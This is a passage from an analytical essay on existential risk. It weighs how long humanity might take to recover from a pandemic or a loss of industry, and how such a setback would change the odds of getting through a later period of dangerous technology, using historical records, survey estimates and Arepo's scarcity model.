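But a catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually can still be a long way off. At a risk of 0.3% a century, humanity could expect to last about 30,000 years, and a stall would take more than 20,000 years to remove half of the future's value. At 3.6%, it would take about 1,900 years. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest for a stall that begins after weapons have become much cheaper and more destructive, and for one that lasts many centuries. A stall of one or two centuries at today's level of technology does far less damage, unless the present state risk is much higher than Ord thinks.

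### Whether a setback could help

If most of the danger comes from transitions, a delay might even be good for humanity, because people could use the time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which slower technology is safer. The danger is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to technology, as it might if treaties and institutions improved over time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, humanity's chance of survival is 37% when technology is frozen at its starting level (k = 0), 14% when k is one half, and zero when k is 1 or more. Any delay to technology helps in this example, because the danger rises with technology and x falls with time regardless.

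Suppose humanity still has to make a transition with a 10% chance of disaster, Ord's figure for AI, and a pandemic delays the transition by a century. The table shows how far preparation during the extra century would have to reduce that 10% for the delay to do no harm.

| State risk in the added century | Transition risk must fall from 10% to |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 9.7% |
| 3.6% | 6.6% |
| 8.7% | 1.4% |

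The lowest figure would require only trivial progress on safety, while the highest would require people to remove nearly all the transition risk. Someone who thinks AI is the main danger and that state risks are currently small could reasonably conclude that the pandemic in Case A slightly improves humanity's long-term prospects, despite the two billion deaths.

Research on deliberate pauses seems to support this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives an example in which a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of AI to 36% of what it would have been. During a pause, transition risk stops, and the state risk of existing systems falls as researchers learn more. But in these models the researchers keep their computers, their salaries and a larger share of the world's attention, whereas a disaster would cause the delay without providing the research. Gan's results suggest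 that the research matters more than the delay. In the main example, moving computing power from customers to safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the best rule tested that also slows AI development lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

Conflict is another reason for doubt. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich or poor they are. A disaster that left some countries much stronger than others could increase that fear. The survivors might then spend an extra century preparing for war with one another and postpone work on the dangers they share.

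Survivors would also have to believe that protecting the future was worth the effort. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who expect a prosperous future make greater sacrifices to protect it, even before the prosperity arrives. A disaster that convinced people their best days were over would make them less willing to sacrifice. They would be less willing still if governments lost trust in each other, since each would doubt that the others were making the same sacrifices.

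A delay leaves transition risk unchanged only if the transition has not yet happened. A disaster that destroys a technology people have already introduced safely may force them to introduce it again. If each introduction carries a 10% existential risk, repeating it once removes 10% of the future's expected value, and repeating it three times removes about 27%, even if the years in between carry no risk. Survivors with good records of how their ancestors managed the first introduction might do better the second time.

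## How long recovery would take and what odds would follow

Case A assumes a setback of one century and Case B a setback of two. No disaster has set the modern world back that far, so any estimate of recovery time relies on older or smaller disasters, a few engineering studies and much guesswork. How long recovery would take is a separate question from whether people would recover at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the two because a society might lose essential capacities for generations, or even centuries, and still be able to regain them.

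### The record of pandemics and wars

The table gives the death tolls that GiveWell lists for four of the worst disasters on record.

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

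Only the Black Death is comparable in scale to the pandemic in Case A.

None of the four seems to have set technology back by a century. Europe's population took about two hundred years to return to its pre-plague level, but Europeans were printing books with movable type only a hundred years after the plague. The Second World War sped up some kinds of research, including nuclear weapons research, so it may have made the time of perils start sooner.

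A modern population might also regrow faster than medieval Europe's did. If it lost a quarter of its members and then grew by 1% a year, it would regain its old size in 29 years. If Case A delayed existential security by 29 years instead of a hundred, the pandemic would remove about 6% of the future's expected value instead of 20%. That growth rate may be too optimistic, because birth rates are falling in most of the world and the surviving population might not grow at all.

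The record is weak evidence, partly because even the Black Death's toll is uncertain. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* reports that medieval data on deaths are scarce and fragmentary, and that the best studies cover places with unusually good records, such as parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands. Mortality elsewhere may have been quite different.

The plague also didn't kill at random. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* puts the toll at 30–50% of Europeans and describes earlier research on skeletons from a London plague cemetery, which found that older adults and people already in poor health were more likely to die. The survivors were therefore younger and healthier on average than the population before the plague. An engineered disease might leave a less favorable mix of survivors, especially if it spread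 fastest in the large cities where most scientists and engineers work.

Beckstead compared humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling but knows very little about trees. The sapling has survived every shock so far, but its owner can't be confident that it will still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches. Beckstead also pointed out that the Second World War might have ended worse, with serious consequences for social progress. People who judge the danger of world wars by how well things turned out may be relying on luck.

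In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to estimate how prehistoric populations changed in size over 30,000 years. More people leave more remains, so the number of dated objects from a period roughly indicates how many people were alive. Most declines took between 100 and 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000.

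Societies that had been through more declines tended to recover faster, which is a bad sign for the modern world because it has been through few. But those societies were small groups of foragers and early farmers, who had no medicine or written instructions. Their recovery times are also for population, so they are weak evidence of how long a scientific society would take to resume its research.

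Modern cities have recovered much faster. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bombing. But it had help from the rest of Japan and, later, from a growing world economy. A disaster on every continent might leave no undamaged region to send food, machines or skilled workers.

### Losing electricity and industry

A pandemic is more likely to cause a century's delay if it also breaks the systems that keep people alive. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, workers stay home because they are ill, afraid or in quarantine. Storms damage the grid and too few engineers are available to repair it, so small blackouts accumulate. Power supply and demand then become so unbalanced that power stations shut down automatically, and there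 aren't enough staff to restart them.

Telephones, water pumps and oil wells fail without electricity, which prevents replacement parts from reaching the grid. People leave the cities to find food and water, and large-scale cooperation breaks down. In this scenario, Case A turns into something like Case B.

Electricity could also fail for other reasons. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* considers four possible causes of a worldwide failure, including nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. These would harm nobody directly, but each would send out a pulse that damages electronics over a huge area, and one could affect the whole contiguous United States. Denkenberger and colleagues also consider extreme solar storms and coordinated physical or computer attacks on power grids.

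The engineering studies give only a minimum for the length of the setback. Large power transformers are often custom-built, and manufacturers currently need 12–24 months to make one when their factories have power. If a disaster destroyed thousands of transformers and the grid that supplies the factories, the delay could be many times longer, but nobody has shown that it would last two centuries. If the survivors of Case B restored power and resumed progress after 20 years, with the danger at 40% a century, the failure would remove about 10% of the future's value instead of 64%.

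People's actions in the first few months might matter more than how long repairs take. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the world stores only a few months' food. They think that farming without industry could still feed everyone, but that many people live too far from the farms and would have no fuel to transport the food. The review *No Place to Hide?* suggests that regions that already use little fertiliser or pesticide could keep producing about as much food as now. Plenty of wood for fuel and a stockpile of critical industrial goods would also help. Many smallholders might therefore cope better than people in rich countries, although rich countries do most of the world's advanced research.

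Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential each disaster would remove, so that they could compare the value of preparing for such disasters with the value of research on AI safety. They did not try to estimate how long a setback would last. One version of their estimate used mostly Denkenberger's own inputs and surveys of other people, and the other used Anders Sandberg's inputs.

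| Event | Source of the estimate | Chance per year | Long-term potential lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total loss of the world's industry | Poll at a 2018 conference | 0.3% | 16% |
| Near-total loss of the world's industry | Sandberg | 0.09% | 7% |
| Loss of a tenth of the world's industry | Survey about food shortages | 3% | 13% |
| Loss of a tenth of the world's industry | Sandberg | 0.4% | 0.4% |

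Only the last column comes from the polls and surveys, and its figures are much less reliable than they look. The 16% is the average answer from people who attended a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. They chose between four ranges, the highest of which was 10–100%. About half chose that range, and Denkenberger and colleagues recorded each of those answers as 30%. The average would have been about 6% if everyone in that group had meant 10%, and about 51% if they had all meant 100%.

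The 13% is even less reliable, because it comes from a survey of researchers about a different event, a 10% fall in the world's food supply. Combined with a 3% yearly chance, it implies that partial losses of industry alone would reduce humanity's potential by about a third every century, roughly twice Ord's figure for all existential risk. Sandberg's 0.4% is also inconsistent with the range he gave, 0.001% to 0.1%, which implies an average of about 0.03%.

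The figures for a near-total loss are more believable. Judging by them, people who have thought about such an event seem to expect it to do serious long-term damage but not to destroy most of humanity's prospects. Both averages are far below the 64% in Case B, even though they include every route to lasting damage, such as permanent collapse and worse values, not just a longer time of perils.

Preparation might reduce the loss cheaply. Protecting electrical grids worldwide against solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost around $100 billion, but Denkenberger and colleagues propose a backup plan costing about $30 million. It includes a shortwave radio network, tested instructions for making hand tools and animal-drawn vehicles, and government plans for moving people closer to food. The conference poll implied that this would reduce the long-term damage from a global failure by 40% on average,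 while Sandberg, a co-author, estimated only 3%. Denkenberger's organisation, ALLFED, works on such preparations, so Sandberg's lower estimate is a useful check.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

A longer or deeper disaster might leave people without industry for generations. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched civilisational collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, distinguished a collapse that leads fairly directly to extinction from one that people survive without ever regaining advanced technology. The second is harder to assess because it depends on why technology advanced in the first place.

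There are good reasons to expect survivors to rebuild. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so it is probably not a rare discovery. The evidence is weaker for industry, which began only once, in Britain, but British methods spread so quickly that other regions had little chance to industrialise on their own. Song China had developed printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery centuries earlier, which suggests that industry could have started elsewhere.

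Even if survivors returned to hunting and gathering, recovery would probably take thousands of years, not hundreds of thousands. Farming took roughly 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. Societies typically needed another 2,500 years to become large and complex, and the change to modern industry took about 500. If the natural risk is one in ten thousand per century, as Ord estimates, humanity would have a 99.5% chance of surviving those 5,000 years, as long as nobody had dangerous technology. Survivors might redevelop industry much faster than their ancestors developed it, because they would know that electricity and vaccines were possible and would have books explaining how to make them.

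In notes to *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from a severe catastrophe at 95% or more with current natural resources, and below 90% if people had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. By these estimates, depletion would at least double the chance that humanity never recovers, from 5% or less to more than 10%.

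Denkenberger and colleagues list further reasons for doubt. The climate might be less stable than it has been during the past 10,000 years, when every farming civilisation arose. Survivors might also lose technical knowledge for good. Having an example doesn't always prevent this, since European builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for centuries while the Pantheon still stood.

Having few survivors could also hinder recovery. Two essays in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism* challenge the idea that a small population would naturally grow back. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, by Alexandrie and Eden, uses models of family size in which the population often stays permanently smaller. In the other essay, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that technological progress depends on having enough people. If both are right, a disaster that killed most of humanity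 could also stop the growth needed to rebuild. This seems most likely if survivors kept modern attitudes to family size, though over many generations, groups that wanted more children would become a larger part of the population.

Other writers are less concerned with whether people would regain their technology than with where the rebuilt civilisation would go. In his chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers permanent collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. In a 2019 study of civilisation's long-term trajectories, Seth Baum and colleagues also allow that a catastrophe could fundamentally change that course without ending human life.

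Arepo complains that "recovery" has no settled meaning, and these writers do use it in different ways. MacAskill discusses recovery only as far as regaining industry. Alexandrie and Eden ask whether the population returns to its former size. Denkenberger and colleagues distinguish industrial civilisation from a more basic kind, meaning cities or cooperation beyond the clan, which could survive the loss of industrial civilisation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recovery means restoring enough of the capacities that sustain a global civilisation, even if the new institutions don't resemble the old ones.

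Arepo's definition of recovery is the most useful for the argument about prolonged danger. Under this definition, a civilisation has recovered when it regains enough technology to cause its own collapse. Humanity reached that point in about 1945, so a civilisation that has just recovered is at the start of a new time of perils.

### The odds in a second time of perils

Arepo's 2025 essay contains a simpler model than the earlier ones, with only two quantities at first:

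chance of success = (1 − r)^N

Here r is the yearly risk that people use technology to collapse their civilisation, and N is the number of years they need to get through the time of perils. Success means settling other stars without another collapse on the way.

A rebuilt civilisation might need more years because its predecessors used the best resources. People burn fossil fuels and split uranium, so later generations can't use them again. Copper and phosphorus still exist after use, but people scatter them so widely that collecting them becomes expensive. Arepo compares this to a civilisation that lives on the fruit of one enormous apple tree. Each generation builds taller ladders, and if the civilisation falls and loses its ladders, the next one finds no apples on the lower branches.

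Arepo represents the extra difficulty by multiplying N by a factor f after each collapse. For the k-th civilisation, counting the present one as the first:

chance of success = (1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1))

The table shows the formula's results for several values. The column for the present civilisation leaves out the 80 years it has already survived. A factor of 1 means resources are no scarcer than before.

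| Yearly risk | Years needed the first time | Now | After one collapse, factor 1 | Factor 1.4 | Factor 4 | Factor 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 360 | 76% | 70% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 120 | 89% | 70% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 360 | 43% | 34% | 22% | 1.3% | under 0.01% |
| 1.6% | 120 | 52% | 14% | 6% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |

In the top row, a collapse lowers the chance of success from 96% to 84% even if scarcity adds only two-fifths to the time needed. Scarcity causes less than half of that fall. The rest occurs because the rebuilt civilisation has to live through all 120 years, while the present one has only 40 left. With a factor of 16, scarcity causes almost all of the fall.

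These numbers are rough guesses. The 120-year figure is double Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to build a colony on Mars. The 360-year figure is based on the more cautious answers from five people in the effective altruism movement. The two lower yearly risks come from published estimates that Shulman and Thornley collected, mainly for nuclear war and pandemics.

Arepo bases the 1.6% on three occasions when nuclear war was close. The first is the Cuban missile crisis, for which Arepo accepts Kennedy's estimate of at least one in three. During the same crisis, one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to approve a nuclear launch, and in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to report what looked like an American attack. Arepo guesses the odds in each case and calculates a 35% chance that the world would have avoided nuclear war since 1945. That equals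 a yearly risk of 1.3%, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to allow for other close calls and other dangers. But a nuclear war wouldn't necessarily cause civilisation to collapse, so 1.6% is probably too high for r.

Arepo bases the factors for scarcity, the most speculative numbers of all, loosely on how much energy people get back for each unit they spend on obtaining it:

- A factor of 1.4 might apply if nuclear power or well-designed renewable energy made up for most of the missing fuel.
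- A factor of 4 might apply if a few fossil deposits remained within reach and nuclear power made a respectable contribution.
- A factor of 16 might apply if most energy had to come from solar power no better than today's, or if scarce minerals, disease and a damaged climate made one another's effects worse.

The formula also leaves out later attempts, which matter a great deal when the factor is small. If people recovered after every collapse and kept trying, their eventual chance of success after the first collapse, using the top row, would be over 99% with a factor of 1.4, about 67% with a factor of 4, and only 15% with a factor of 16. A single collapse would then do almost no long-term harm if resources were only slightly scarcer, but would leave humanity with one poor chance if they were much scarcer.

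Even mild scarcity becomes serious if recovery isn't certain. If each collapse had a 10% chance of being permanent, the eventual chance of success with a factor of 1.4 would fall from over 99% to 88%. Almost all of that loss comes from the possibility of never recovering, so in this version how likely MacAskill thinks recovery is matters more than the odds in the second time of perils.

Small factors do add up over many collapses. With a factor of 1.4, the fifth civilisation would have a 62% chance of direct success, and the ninth would have 15%. (Arepo's essay has the odds falling to these levels sooner, in the fourth and fifth civilisations, but this doesn't follow from the formula.)

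Michael Dickens raised a more basic objection in the comments. He thought the story of the apple tree was really about recovery, because people who have rebuilt the tall ladders can reach the remaining apples as easily as anyone before them. Arepo called this a good point. The model depends on scarcity slowing people down even after they have regained dangerous technology. That could happen if a project such as settling space takes huge amounts of energy and metal, while making a deadly pathogen takes very little. If nuclear or solar power solves the energy problem by the time people can build such weapons, the factor for the second time of perils might be close to 1, even if the recovery was very slow.

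The yearly risk might also change after a collapse. Another commenter suggested that a society with few non-renewable resources would have to become more sustainable, which might make it more careful in other ways. But old nuclear weapons might survive, and then people would face some of the danger before they could build new ones.

None of this applies directly to Case A or Case B as originally described, because their survivors don't fall all the way back to an earlier stage and start again. Scarcity would make little difference to a hundred-year delay, except that people would use up more resources while they waited.

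### What survivors could salvage

A ruined civilisation leaves behind much useful material. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that this could make things at least as easy for a later civilisation as they were for ours. Cities contain refined steel, copper and aluminium, so survivors could melt down cars instead of searching for ore. They could also learn how a generator works by taking one apart.

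According to Arepo, salvage would help, but probably only a little. Scrap is scattered over hundreds of miles, whereas a mine's ore is in one place that a railway can serve. Metal also corrodes, and Arepo suggests that much of it might be gone after about 500 years, although the evidence for this figure is a passage in a popular book about a world without people. Recycling also loses some metal each time. If people lost 5% in each round and recycled everything once a decade, about half would be gone after 130 years.

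This reply is strong against the hope that salvage could support one civilisation after another, but weaker against the hope that it could support a quick recovery from a single collapse. People who began rebuilding within a few decades would find most of the metal still usable, and with a much smaller population they would have far more of it per person than people have today. They could not, however, salvage the coal that has already been burned.

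Knowledge might be even more valuable than metal, and it is cheaper to protect. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, treats how fully and how soon a civilisation recovers as things that people can improve in advance. One proposal is a "recovery kit", a store of the most important knowledge for rebuilding. The writer Lewis Dartnell has worked out what a minimal version would need to cover, from farming and medicine to power generation. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic already does something similar for agriculture and holds more than a million seed samples.

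A rebuilt civilisation would have to move faster than its predecessor to have the same chance of reaching safety as people have now. In Arepo's most hopeful case, with the same yearly risk, it would have to get through its whole time of perils in 40 years, three times as fast as the first civilisation. Salvage and good instructions might make that possible, especially if the old civilisation had nearly reached safety and left a record of how it got that far.

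Speeding up the recovery would do little for humanity's long-term future on its own. A recovery kit that taught survivors to farm and make steel might spare them a thousand years of poverty, which would be an excellent reason to provide one. But by Ord's figure for natural risk, it would raise their chance of surviving those years by only about 0.1%. The kit would help the long-term future far more if it made a permanent collapse less likely, or if it included what people had learned about controlling pathogens and preventing nuclear war.
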